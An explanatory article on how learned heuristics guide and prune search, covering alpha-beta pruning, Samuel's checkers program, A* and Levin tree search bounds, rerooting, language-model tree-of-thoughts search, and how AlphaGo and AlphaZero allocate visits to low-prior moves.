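# Learned heuristics in search, and whether search finds what the training data did not contain

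## What does it mean to prune a search with a learned heuristic?

In computer science, a search looks through a set of candidates, called the search space, for one that meets some condition. The candidates may be sequences of moves in a game, routes through a maze, mathematical constructions or proofs. Many search spaces are too large for a program to examine every candidate. Pruning a search means leaving parts of its space unexamined. A heuristic is a fallible rule or function that estimates which options are promising, and so which parts of the space the search can skip. Programmers long wrote heuristics by hand. A learned heuristic is a function that a program adjusts during training until its estimates fit a set of examples, such as recorded games or finished proofs.

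Noughts and crosses is small enough to search completely. The first player has nine squares to choose from, the second then has eight, and so on, so there are 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which the players can fill the board. There are fewer real games, because many end before the board is full. A computer can play through all of them within seconds and show that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Such a search is usually pictured as a tree. The empty board is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and a path from the root to a finished board is one game. The branching factor is the number of options at a step, and the depth is the number of steps along a path.

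If every position offers *b* moves and every game lasts *d* moves, the tree contains *b*<sup>*d*</sup> paths. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10<sup>123</sup> sequences for chess and 10<sup>360</sup> for Go. A computer that checked a billion billion sequences a second would need about 10<sup>98</sup> years for the chess tree. Claude Shannon pointed out in 1949 that one can solve any game with finitely many states by drawing out the whole tree (Grosse and Ba, *CSC421/2516 Lecture 22*), but the trees for chess and Go are too large for this to work in practice.

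### Pruning that cannot lose the answer

A search can safely skip some branches because nothing in them could change the result. Explaining why requires a way to score positions in a game with an opponent. Minimax gives each position a value for the first player, working back from the ends of the tree to the root. A position's value is the highest among the positions one move away if it is the first player's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's.

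In this example, the first player can choose A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers below follow a worked example in Hasegawa-Johnson's *Reinforcement Learning for Two-Player Games* (2020). The search processes them row by row, from left to right.

| First player's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worth of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | at least 8 | at least 9 | 6 |
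| B | 5 | skipped | skipped | at most 5 |
| C | 3 | skipped | skipped | at most 3 |

Move A guarantees the first player 6. Once the search finds a reply to B that holds the first player to 5, it can rule out B, whatever the other two replies are worth. It rules out C in the same way. The search has looked at five of the nine replies and reached the same answer as it would have from all nine. This method, alpha-beta pruning, is named after two values that are updated during the search: alpha, the highest value the first player can already force, and beta, the lowest value the opponent can already force. A branch whose value must fall outside the range between them cannot change the result.

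In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, a 1967 report on a checkers program, Samuel wrote that alpha-beta pruning carries no hazards. The program chooses exactly the moves it would have chosen without the pruning, so Samuel did not count alpha-beta as a heuristic.

The saving depends on the order in which the search examines the moves. With the best order, it examines about 2*b* − 1 positions over two levels of the tree, where a full search examines *b*², so a search to depth *d* examines on the order of *b*<sup>*d*/2</sup> positions. This reduces the branching factor to about its square root, or lets the search go twice as deep in the same time. Samuel's example has a branching factor of 8, which ideal ordering reduces to 2.83. Looking ten moves ahead then takes some 66,000 positions, or about five minutes on the computer of the day. Without pruning, it would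 have taken a billion positions and more than a thousand hours. With a poor order, much of this saving is lost. If the search in the table had started with C, then B, then A, it might have had to examine all nine replies.

Hasegawa-Johnson points out that the best order puts the best move first, but that anyone who knew the best move would not need to search. A program can instead order the moves by a guess. Samuel's program searched two or three moves deep from each position and sorted the moves by how good they looked. In real play, alpha-beta alone reduced the branching factor of checkers from about 6 to about 4, and the best ordering that Samuel had tried reduced it to 2.6. A trained network can also supply the guess. If the heuristic decides only the order and the search runs to completion, a bad guess slows the search but cannot make the answer wrong, because alpha-beta still checks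 every branch that could matter.

That proviso is hard to meet. The square root of 10<sup>123</sup> is still above 10<sup>61</sup>.

### Pruning that can lose it

To go further, a search has to skip branches that might matter. Samuel called this forward pruning, because the program discards a move on the way down the tree, before it has seen what follows. The checkers program kept fewer moves the deeper it went, until only two or three remained at each position near the depth limit. It also abandoned lines whose provisional score fell too far outside the range between alpha and beta. Samuel acknowledged the danger that a shallow score can always differ from the score a deeper search would give, which is the reason for looking ahead at all.

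The heuristic had trouble with sacrifices, which checkers players call pitch moves. The player gives up a piece for a better position and wins it back, or wins the game, some moves later. A survey two moves deep includes the lost piece but ends before the compensation, so the program may prune a strong move as a blunder. Samuel extended the survey to three moves whenever the first two included a capture. This caught some sacrifices but missed those in which a quiet move came before the second sacrifice. He also tried keeping a separate list of the most promising sacrifices and following up the best of them, but most of the extra moves were worthless and the list required too much bookkeeping. Most moves that seem to give away a piece for nothing do exactly that, so the heuristic is usually right to prune them, but finding the exceptions means searching many worthless moves.

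Trained networks allow much more drastic cuts. Hasegawa-Johnson describes a Go search that keeps only the four or five moves, out of as many as 361, that a network considers most probable, and notes that this usually works but is not guaranteed to. The risk of cutting the right option grows with the length of the path. If a heuristic keeps the right option 95 times in 100 at each step, and its errors are independent, a ten-step solution remains in the search only about 60 times in 100.

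How much harm a pruning error does depends on whether the search can undo it. *Move-Pruning Techniques for Monte-Carlo Go* (Bouzy, 2006) distinguished hard from soft pruning for a program that judged moves by playing random games from them. The program played at least 50 games per move, kept an average score with a margin of error, and dropped a move once the top of its range fell below the bottom of some other move's range. But the leading move's average tends to fall as more games are played, so a move that looked clearly inferior after 50 games may not look so after 500. Hard pruning removes such a move permanently, while soft pruning allows it to become a candidate again. Bouzy considered soft pruning more precise, though the paper's experiments used hard pruning.

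Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind modern Go programs, is soft in this sense. It spends most of its visits on moves that look good so far, but it can still visit a neglected move later. In practice, though, search time is limited, and if it runs out before the search returns to a neglected move, the effect is the same as if the program had deleted that move.

### Policy, value function and verifier

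Three parts of a search can come from training, and they fail in different ways.

A policy gives each option at a step a probability of being worth trying. An option's prior is its probability before any search has been done on it. A policy narrows the tree because the search tries the likely options first, or only those.

A value function estimates how good a position or partial solution is. It reduces the depth of a search, because the search can stop at a position and use the estimate in place of the whole subtree below. Silver and colleagues present this as one of the two general ways to shrink a game search, and AlphaGo used a neural network for each. With a perfect value function, looking one move ahead would be enough to play perfectly. Such functions exist for small parts of a game. Hasegawa-Johnson gives the example of chess with three pieces left, which has at most 64³, or about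 262,000, arrangements. A program can work backwards from the finished positions and store the exact result of every arrangement in half a megabyte. No such table is feasible for a full board, so the program has to use an estimate.

A verifier judges finished candidates. The rules of chess are a verifier, since they determine whether a position is checkmate. A proof checker is a program that verifies that each line of a formally written proof follows from the lines before it. For many constructions, a short scoring program is enough, such as one that counts how many pairs in a set of points lie exactly one unit apart. All of these are exact. A verifier can also be a trained model, such as one that grades solutions written in ordinary prose, but then it makes mistakes.

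The difference between a learned verifier and an exact one matters more in a larger search. Suppose a learned verifier wrongly accepts one bad candidate in ten thousand. This will seldom cause trouble among a hundred candidates, but among a million it lets through about a hundred wrong answers. If the problem is so hard that only one of the million is right, nearly everything the search returns is wrong. An exact verifier accepts no wrong answers, however many candidates it checks. A poor policy can still waste time by proposing bad candidates, or miss the solution by leaving out the right option.

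That last limitation matters more in mathematics than in board games. The rules of Go list the legal moves, so a policy only has to rank them. Nobody can list all the possible next steps of a proof, because a step may introduce any formula or auxiliary object. The trained model therefore has to generate the options as well as rank them, and any step it never generates is implicitly pruned.

### Samuel's program, and Newell and Simon's account

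Learned heuristics are nearly as old as game programs. In 1959, Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program that learned its own evaluation function, the forerunner of today's value functions. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting boards by a weighted sum of features, such as piece advantage and freedom to move. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the piece count. The program used 16 of these at a time and learned their weights.

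It found them by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights during play, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and took over Alpha's when Alpha did well enough. Alpha compared the score it had given a board directly with the score it got by looking ahead, then adjusted its weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score. The search thus trained the heuristic, which then guided the next search. Samuel reported that eight to ten hours of machine time were enough for a program to learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

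Samuel's program could only reweight features that a person had thought of, and Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it generate new ones. Yet its play did not look human. An earlier version that memorised positions soon learned to imitate the openings of masters, but the version that learned weights "has never learned to play in a conventional manner". Its openings were weak, but its middle game was good.

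By the mid-1970s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, had described problem solving in general as search. On their view, to have a problem is to have a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, but no candidate yet that passes the test. Solving the problem intelligently means generating solutions early. This is possible only if the solutions follow some pattern that the generator can use. If they were scattered at random through the space, no method would on average do better than blind trial.

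Newell and Simon connected this with the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is. Plato answered that all learning is recollection, but Newell and Simon answered that a searcher can have a test for a thing without having the thing, and can draw new information from the problem itself in addition to what it remembers.

A learned heuristic makes it harder to see how a search could find anything unlike known examples, because much of what guides the search was learned from those examples. A policy trained to predict the moves of strong players gives low probability to moves that strong players do not make, and a model trained on published proofs favours the kinds of steps that people publish. Grosse and Ba's account of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol contains evidence both for and against search finding something new.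 Some of the program's moves seemed bizarre to experts but turned out to be very good, and its one loss came when Lee played a move unlike anything in the training data.

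## How much work does a good heuristic save, and what does a surprising solution cost?

A search can find a solution that its heuristic ranks low, but it has to do more work first. Theorists have calculated how much more for problems without an opponent, such as puzzles, route-finding and planning, where the task is to find a path from a starting position to a goal. They usually measure work by the number of nodes expanded, where expanding a node of the search tree means generating all the nodes one step beyond it. The theory is most complete for searches guided by estimates of the distance to the goal (a form of value function) or by policies.

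### Estimates of distance

A\*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, gives each node *n* a score *f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*), where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start to the node and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the number still to go. The algorithm repeatedly expands the node with the lowest score until it reaches a goal. If the estimate is never too high, the algorithm returns a shortest path. Zahavi, Felner and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting the Performance of IDA\*, using Conditional Distributions*, give the example of the sliding-tile puzzle, where adding up how many squares each tile is from its proper place gives an estimate that cannot be too high, because each move shifts one tile by one square.

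A\* expands only the nodes on a shortest path if its estimate is perfect, and spreads out evenly from the start if it has no estimate. Pohl (1969), in *Some Results on a Formal Theory of Heuristic Search*, calculated that in a tree where every node has two children, a search that spreads evenly expands on average 2<sup>*k*</sup> + 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> − ½ nodes to reach a goal *k* steps away. For a goal 20 steps away, that is about 1.6 million nodes, compared with 21 with a perfect estimate.

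Real estimates fall in between. *Heuristic Search Viewed as Path Finding in a Graph* (Pohl, 1970) analyzes the worst case for an estimate that is never wrong by more than ε steps: the estimate is ε too high all along the right path and ε too low everywhere else. If the goal is *k* steps away, nodes on the right path score *k* + ε. A node *m* steps down a wrong turning scores *k* + 2*m* − ε, because the search has gone *m* steps out of its way and would have to come *m* steps back. A\* therefore follows each of the *k* wrong turnings for at most ε steps before it returns to the right path, for a total of 2<sup>ε</sup>*k* + 1 expansions. For a fixed error, the number of expansions grows only in proportion to the distance. With an error of three steps, A\* needs at most 161 expansions for a goal 20 steps away and 1,601 for a goal 200 steps away.

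The work grows much faster if the error is a fixed percentage of the distance. With estimates up to 10% out, by the same reasoning, A\* can go about two steps down an early wrong turning when the goal is 20 steps away, but about 20 steps when it is 200 away, and a side branch 20 steps deep has about a million nodes. Gaschnig (1977), in *Exactly How Good Are Heuristics?*, derived a general formula for the worst-case amount of work in terms of relative error. Zahavi and colleagues summarize these results as showing that search work grows linearly with solution length when the absolute error is constant, but exponentially when the relative error is constant. Gaschnig also showed that the work is polynomial if the error grows with the logarithm of the distance. In Pohl's formula, setting ε to log<sub>2</sub> *k* turns 2<sup>ε</sup>*k* into *k*². Even logarithmic growth is a demanding requirement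 for a trained network, because its error must hardly increase as the goal gets farther away.

Even when a heuristic is off by only one step, A\* may have to examine millions of states if the search space is not a tree with a single goal. Pohl had already called the assumption of such a tree the major defect of the 1969 analysis, since most problem spaces contain loops and many alternative solutions. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) counts the states A\* must examine in standard planning problems when its heuristic is the true distance minus a small constant. In one of these problems, Gripper, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With an error of one step, A\* must examine 125 states for four balls and more than five million for 16 balls, although the shortest plan for 16 balls has only 47 steps. Once the error exceeds two steps, A\* does essentially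 no better than blind search. In another problem, the top block of a tower must be moved to the bottom. With 15 blocks and an error of one step, A\* must examine about 103 million states.

The assumption of no transpositions (different sequences of steps that lead to the same state) fails because the robot can carry the balls in any order. As a result, about half of all reachable states lie on some shortest plan if the number of balls is even, and nearly all of them do if it is odd. An estimate that is one step too low makes each of these states look as though it might lead to a plan shorter than the true shortest one, and A\* has to examine them all to rule this out.

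Much of that work goes into proving that no shorter plan exists. Helmert and Röger note that a planner willing to accept any plan solved all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds, while neither of two leading optimal planners could solve more than eight. Mathematicians looking for a proof will normally accept a long one, so the Gripper result is less discouraging for searches like theirs, which need only some solution. It still shows that a heuristic's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how much work it will save. In *On the Value of Good Advice*, Dinh et al. (2007) proved upper bounds for A\* with estimates accurate to within a small factor. These bounds depend on how the lengths or costs of the available solutions are distributed.

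### Path probabilities

A policy allows a simpler guarantee for a search that will accept any solution. The path probability π(*n*) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to each step from the root to a node *n*. Levin tree search, which Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, expands nodes in increasing order of *d*(*n*)/π(*n*), where *d*(*n*) is the node's depth. For any solution *s*, the search reaches a solution after at most *d*(*s*)/π(*s*) expansions, plus one for the root.

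A search that always expands the most probable node and ignores depth can run forever. Suppose the policy gives probability ½ to each of two first steps. The left one leads to an endless corridor with no further choices, so every node in it keeps probability ½. The right one leads to a tree that branches in two at every step, where nodes two or more steps from the root have probability ¼ or less. The search would continue down the corridor forever and never expand those nodes. If it instead expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, the ratio rises with each step down the corridor, so the search eventually turns to the tree on the right.

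The proof of the bound is short. Let *s* be the solution with the lowest cost, and call that cost *c* = *d*(*s*)/π(*s*).

1. Along any path, depth grows and probability never does, so the cost never falls. Every node that the search expands up to and including *s* therefore has a cost of at most *c*.
2. Take the part of the tree that the search has expanded, and look at its tips, the nodes with no expanded children. Since a tip *t* costs at most *c*, its depth *d*(*t*) is at most *c* × π(*t*).
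3. Every expanded node other than the root lies on the path to some tip, so there are no more of these nodes than the depths of the tips added together.
4. Each node divides its probability among its children, and the root has probability 1, so the probabilities of the tips add up to at most 1. The depths of the tips then add up to at most *c*.

No other algorithm can have a much better worst-case guarantee. Orseau and Lelis (2021), in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, proved that for every policy and every search algorithm, there is a problem on which the algorithm needs at least (*d*(*s*) − 2)/π(*s*) expansions. Their proof uses a tree in which the policy divides its probability among several corridors leading from the root. They let the algorithm run for a while, find the corridor where the depth reached divided by the corridor's probability is smallest, and place the solution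 two steps beyond that depth. If this smallest ratio is *r*, the depth reached in each corridor is at least *r* times that corridor's probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the algorithm has already made at least *r* expansions. For a solution at depth 20, the upper bound is 20/π(*s*) and the lower bound is 18/π(*s*). The lower bound applies to the worst problem for a given algorithm, and a search with other information may do far better on a particular problem.

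Sampling complete sequences of steps from the policy until one is a solution takes about the same amount of work. If the program knows a depth *D* within which solutions lie, it needs on average at most *D* divided by the total probability of the solutions within that depth, counted in expansions. Sampling is therefore the better choice when many paths lead to a goal and each is improbable, but when there is only one solution, it wastes effort repeating sequences it has already tried. For a single solution at depth 20 in a tree with two equally likely options per step, Levin tree search needs about 2 million expansions and sampling about 21 million.

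### One surprise and several

The table gives the bound *d*/π(*s*) for a 20-step solution under different policies. The last column assumes 1,000 expansions a second, which is slightly faster than the programs in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) ran on a puzzle game.

| Probability of the right option | Bound on expansions | Time |
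|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 at every step | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 63 billion years |
| 0.5 at every step | 21 million | 6 hours |
| 0.9 at every step | 165 | 0.2 seconds |
| 0.9, except one step at 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes |
| 0.9, except two such steps | 13 billion | 5 months |
| 0.9, except three such steps | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 3,800 years |

The first row is a search with no guidance and ten options at each step. Raising the probability of the right option from 0.1 to 0.9 at every step turns an infeasible search into a trivial one. Each step where the policy assigns the right option a probability of 1 in 10,000 instead of 0.9 multiplies the bound by 9,000. A policy that is confident and right 19 times and badly wrong once still gives a faster search than one that is undecided between two options at every step. Three bad misjudgements on one path make the search infeasible.

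The bound is somewhat loose because it counts a node again for every tip below it. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024) tightened it in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* by replacing *d*/π with the sum of 1/π over all the nodes on the path. This reduces the 165 in the table to 73. The tighter bound also depends on where a surprising step comes in the path. With a single step at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 74,000 expansions if that step comes last and about 650,000 if it comes first, since every later node on the path then has a low probability too. With three such steps, the bound is at least 6 trillion wherever they come.

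If the model gives an option probability zero, the search never reaches it. When the program can list the options, its designer can prevent this by sharing a small part of the probability equally among them. Sharing 1% among ten options gives each at least 1 in 1,000, and reduces the probability of any 20-step solution by less than a fifth. This method doesn't work when the model has to generate the options itself, as in a search for proofs.

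A distance estimate can make up for a low probability. Orseau and Lelis combined the two in policy-guided heuristic search, which takes the score Levin tree search gives each node, where lower is better, and multiplies it by a factor of at least 1 that is larger for nodes that look unpromising. The program scores each node as soon as it generates it, so an unlikely step that leads to a promising position can move to the front of the queue. In the ideal case, where the factor is infinite everywhere off the right path, the search goes straight to the solution even if the policy is no better than chance. A poor estimate can make the search slower than using the policy alone. Orseau and Lelis tested the method on a 5 × 5 sliding-tile puzzle, a puzzle from the video game *The Witness*, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get them permanently stuck. It did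 well on all three, while each of the other methods, including Levin tree search, A\* and the selection rule used in AlphaGo, did poorly on at least one. But an estimate helps with a surprising step only if the position after it looks good, and the sacrifices that gave Samuel's checkers program trouble looked bad both before and after the move.

### Breaking up a chain of surprises

Levin tree search measures every path from the root, so the low probabilities of surprising moves multiply. If a program could detect that it had got past the first surprising move, it could start a new search from there, and that move's low probability would no longer add to the work of finding the rest of the solution.

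Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with a tree 100 steps deep in which every node has two children and one of the 2<sup>100</sup> nodes at the bottom is the solution. The tree has 1,000 marked nodes halfway down, called clues, and the solution lies below one of them. A search can recognise a clue only on reaching it. A simple program can find all the clues in about 2<sup>50</sup> steps and then search below each in turn. It visits at most about 1,001 × 2<sup>51</sup> nodes, or 2 × 10<sup>18</sup>, compared with up to 10<sup>30</sup> for a search without clues. Levin tree search cannot use the clues and still needs at least 2<sup>99</sup> visits in the worst case.

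The root-LTS algorithm in effect starts a separate Levin tree search at every node it visits. A function called the rerooter gives each node a weight, and the algorithm divides its effort among the searches in proportion to these weights, so nodes with weight zero get no search of their own. If the solution path is cut into stretches, each stretch has a Levin bound, which can be divided by its starting node's share of the total weight. The number of visits is at most about the largest of the resulting values, however the path is cut.

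Suppose the path with three steps at 1 in 10,000 divides into stretches of seven, seven and six steps, each containing one of those unlikely steps. Suppose also that the program recognises a clue at the end of each of the first two stretches. A seven-step stretch takes at most 7/(0.9<sup>6</sup> × 0.0001), or about 130,000 expansions. The three starting points have equal weights, so the total is at most about 400,000. Without the clues, the bound was 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. In general, if Levin tree search takes time *T*, *q* well-placed rerooting points can reduce this to roughly *q* times the *q*th root of *T*.

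The saving depends on how reliable the clues are. If the program in the example also came across 1,000 misleading clues with the same weight, the bound would rise to about 130 million expansions, still less than two days' work at 1,000 a second. Provably, no algorithm can avoid work that grows in proportion to the number of clues. If misleading clues are common enough, rerooting brings no benefit, and with endless clues of equal weight the search may never find the solution. Giving each new clue less weight than the last prevents this and keeps the search within a logarithmic factor of the guarantee for plain Levin tree search.

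Orseau and colleagues suggest that in theorem proving, a clue could be the proof of a lemma that looks helpful. Another source of clues is a model trained to propose subgoals, which are intermediate states for the search to reach. Tuero and colleagues point out that early methods of this kind could miss a solution because they searched only through the subgoals the model proposed. Later methods restored the guarantee of finding a solution by also keeping the ordinary single steps available.

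Tuero and colleagues built three rerooters for root-LTS that use no explicit subgoals. The first groups the states found so far into clusters, such as the positions within one room, and gives more weight to nodes in small, newly reached clusters. The second gives more weight to nodes that a trained network estimates to be near the goal, and the third adds the two weights. All the systems started with untrained networks, solved what they could, trained on their own solutions, and tried again with a larger search budget if they had made no progress.

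In BoulderDash, a game of collecting diamonds behind locked doors, Tuero and colleagues added increasing amounts of dirt, which was irrelevant to the task but greatly enlarged the search space. With dirt on 10% of the squares, a leading subgoal method took about 11 hours of computing time to train, and the combined rerooter took about 5. At 30%, the subgoal method had solved only 11 of 10,000 training levels when it reached the 278-hour time limit, while the combined rerooter solved all of them in under 17 hours. The subgoal model has to reconstruct whole future states, and they think the dirt took up capacity it needed for keys and diamonds.

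After training, the combined rerooter solved all 100 BoulderDash test levels with about 93 expansions each, while plain Levin tree search solved 10. This comparison overstates how much rerooting improves the search itself, because a search that solves few training levels also produces a badly trained policy. In Sokoban, where plain Levin tree search reached a good policy, the two were much closer, at 1,736 expansions for the combined rerooter and 1,914 for the plain search. A variant of A\* with no policy needed 1,201.

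### Levin tree search with a language model as the policy

A language model gives a probability to every piece of text it might write next, so it can serve as a policy without further training. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) applies Levin tree search to the steps of a model's written reasoning. Each node is a partial solution, and each step is a short passage, such as one move in a plan. To expand a node, the program samples three next steps from the model and removes duplicates. It then expands the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability in the whole tree.

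They compared this with guided depth-first search, which follows the best-looking branch to its end before trying another, and so can commit to a branch because of a slight initial preference. The three kinds of task were rearranging stacks of blocks, proving simple logical conclusions (a test set called PrOntoQA) and sorting five numbers by swapping pairs. In two of them, depth-first search also needed extra queries in which the model judged its own steps. Both programs returned the first finished answer they reached, and the budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

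| Task | Levin tree search, % correct | Depth-first search, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 70.4 | 49.0 |
| Sorting | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Blocks, 2 steps | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Blocks, 4 steps | 28.6 | 19.0 |
| Blocks, 8 steps | 10.6 | 4.6 |
| Blocks, 12 steps | 6.5 | 0.0 |

Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Levin tree search did at least as well as depth-first search in all 28 combinations of model and task, though depth-first search was slightly ahead at some smaller budgets because it reaches a finished answer sooner. Both methods often scored poorly. With a 3-billion-parameter model, neither solved any block problem of 10 or 12 steps. Pendurkar and Sharon say this kind of search can do little when the model's probabilities are a weak guide.

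Their version of the bound also guarantees less than the original. It limits the number of expansions before the search reaches a finished answer, but that answer may be wrong because the program has no exact verifier to reject it. The bound also covers only the tree that the program has sampled. In the earlier example, Levin tree search could find a step with a probability of 1 in 10,000 within half an hour. This program draws only three samples when it expands a node, so such a step has about 3 chances in 10,000 of being among them. If the step is missed, the program never returns to look for it. The sampler also chose each token, a word or part of a word, from the model's 50 most likely, so a step that needed a less likely token could not enter the tree.

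## How do trained networks steer the search in Go and chess programs?

A puzzle-solving program can keep searching until it reaches a goal, but a Go or chess program has to choose a move before its clock runs out, and its opponent answers every move. Its search can still reach a move with a low prior probability, but only after a delay that depends on how the program divides its visits among the moves.

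Hand-written heuristics worked well for chess but not for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), describes Go as so subtle that nobody found good ones, so programs had to learn them from game records or self-play. AlphaGo learned from both in 2016. AlphaGo Zero used only self-play in 2017, and AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

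### The search in AlphaGo

AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves from about 28 million positions in the games of strong players on an online server. In positions it had not seen, its most probable move matched the human's 57% of the time. Silver and colleagues then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves in the games it won more probable and its moves in the games it lost less probable. They also trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position if this copy played both sides. Each of the value network's 30 million training positions came from a different game, because a value network trained on whole games had memorised their results.

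During a game, AlphaGo repeats four steps until its time runs out. One pass through them is a simulation.

1. **Selection.** The program starts from the position on the board and goes down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. **Expansion.** If the search has reached this edge often enough (about 40 times in AlphaGo), the program adds the next position to the tree. The policy network gives each legal move there a prior, and the visit counts of these moves start at zero.
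3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates who is winning. The program also plays the game out to the end with a cruder policy that takes two microseconds per move instead of three milliseconds. AlphaGo averages the estimate and the result of this quick game, called a rollout.
4. **Backup.** The program adds the evaluation to the record of every move on the path it took, so that each move has an up-to-date visit count and average value.

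The score in the first step is

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where

- *Q* is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win;
- *P* is the move's prior;
- *N* is the number of visits to the position so far;
- *n* is the number of those visits that continued with this move;
- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores (AlphaGo used 5).

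The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slowly while the search tries others. Where the visits go depends largely on the priors early in the search and on the average values later.

When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value. A move with few visits can have a high average by luck, but a move gets thousands of visits only if its average stays high as the search examines more replies.

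The reinforcement-learning copy of the policy network won more than 80% of its games against the original, which was trained only on human games. Yet AlphaGo played better when the original supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The variety helps because a search needs good alternatives as well as a good first guess.

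### How long an unlikely move waits

Suppose the leading move has an average value 0.1 higher than the value the program assumes for a move it has not tried. On a scale from −1 to +1, that is five percentage points in the chance of winning. If *c* is 1.5 and we ignore the leading move's own bonus, the search tries the untried move (*n* = 0) once 1.5 × *P* × √*N* exceeds 0.1. That takes about 44 visits to the position if the prior *P* is 0.01, and about 444,000 if it is 0.0001.

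The wait grows as 1/*P*², whereas in Levin tree search the wait for a single unlikely step grows only as 1/*P*. These estimates leave out the leading move's bonus, which matters mainly for short waits. If that move has a prior of 0.9 and has taken every visit so far, including its bonus raises the 44 visits to about 180 but increases the 444,000 by only about 4%.

The gap depends partly on what the program assumes about an untried move. AlphaGo starts a new move's totals at zero, which amounts to assuming an even game. If the player is winning and the leading move stands at 0.6, the gap is 0.6. If the player is losing and every move tried stands at −0.6, an untried move looks better than any of them, and the search soon tries every legal move once. A program that assumes an untried move loses, with a value of −1, searches far more narrowly. The table gives the approximate number of times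 the search visits the position before it first tries an untried move.

| Prior of the move | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.6 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 44 | 1,600 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 4,400 | 160,000 | 444,000 |
| 0.0001 | 444,000 | 16 million | 44 million |

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second in chess. At that rate, 444,000 visits take about seven seconds and 44 million take about 12 minutes, so the search can often reach a single unlikely move in the position on the board.

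The search takes far longer to find a plan that needs two unlikely moves. Suppose each move has a prior of 0.001 and looks 0.1 worse than the best alternative, and the opponent's reply between them is obvious. The search first tries the second move only after visiting the position before it about 4,400 times, so the first move needs about that many visits. While the gap stays at 0.1, the first move's second visit takes four times as many visits to the current position as its first, and its third takes nine times as many. Reaching 4,400 takes about 88 billion visits to the current position, or 17 days at AlphaZero's speed.

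If the position after a move looks good on the first visit, *Q* rises and the search returns to the move at once. *Q* does not rise this early for sacrifices and other moves whose benefit appears only later.

### Training on the results of search

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go but no human games and began with random play. A single network now supplied both the priors and the value estimates, and the program no longer used rollouts. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten a champion, according to DeepMind (2017), which built both programs.

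The training of AlphaZero follows the same loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself and runs a tree search before every move.
2. For each position, it records the share of visits that each move received. At the end of the game, it also records the result.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its priors come closer to the visit shares and its value estimates come closer to the results.
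4. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

Training reduces (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*<sub>*a*</sub> log *p*<sub>*a*</sub>, plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here *z* is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. The sum runs over the legal moves, where *π*<sub>*a*</sub> is move *a*'s share of the visits and *p*<sub>*a*</sub> is its prior. The second term is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares.

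If a move has a prior of 0.02 but the search finds that it leads to good positions and gives it 400 of 800 visits, training moves its prior towards 0.5. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with the higher prior and can use more of its visits to explore what follows the move. The policy learns to predict what the search found, and the better policy lets later searches find more. Samuel's program had already used look-ahead to train its value function, but AlphaZero also uses it to train the policy. Evaluations during the search are only guesses, but the value estimates are checked against the results of finished games, which the rules determine exactly.

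The loop can also make a bad prior worse. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues ran 800 simulations for each move in training. With the gap of 0.1 and *c* = 1.5 from the earlier example, a move with a prior below about 1 in 420 would get no visits in those simulations. Training would then push its prior even lower, toward its visit share of zero.

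To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors of the legal moves in the current position during training. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides one unit of probability among the moves at random. Its parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, with lower values for games with more legal moves. At such low settings, a few moves receive most of the noise. If the noise raises a move's prior from 0.0001 to 0.01, the wait in the example falls from 444,000 visits to 44. Deeper in the tree, the search uses the network's own priors, so the noise doesn't help it find a surprising move three turns ahead. But the program searches again at every turn and adds new noise each time.

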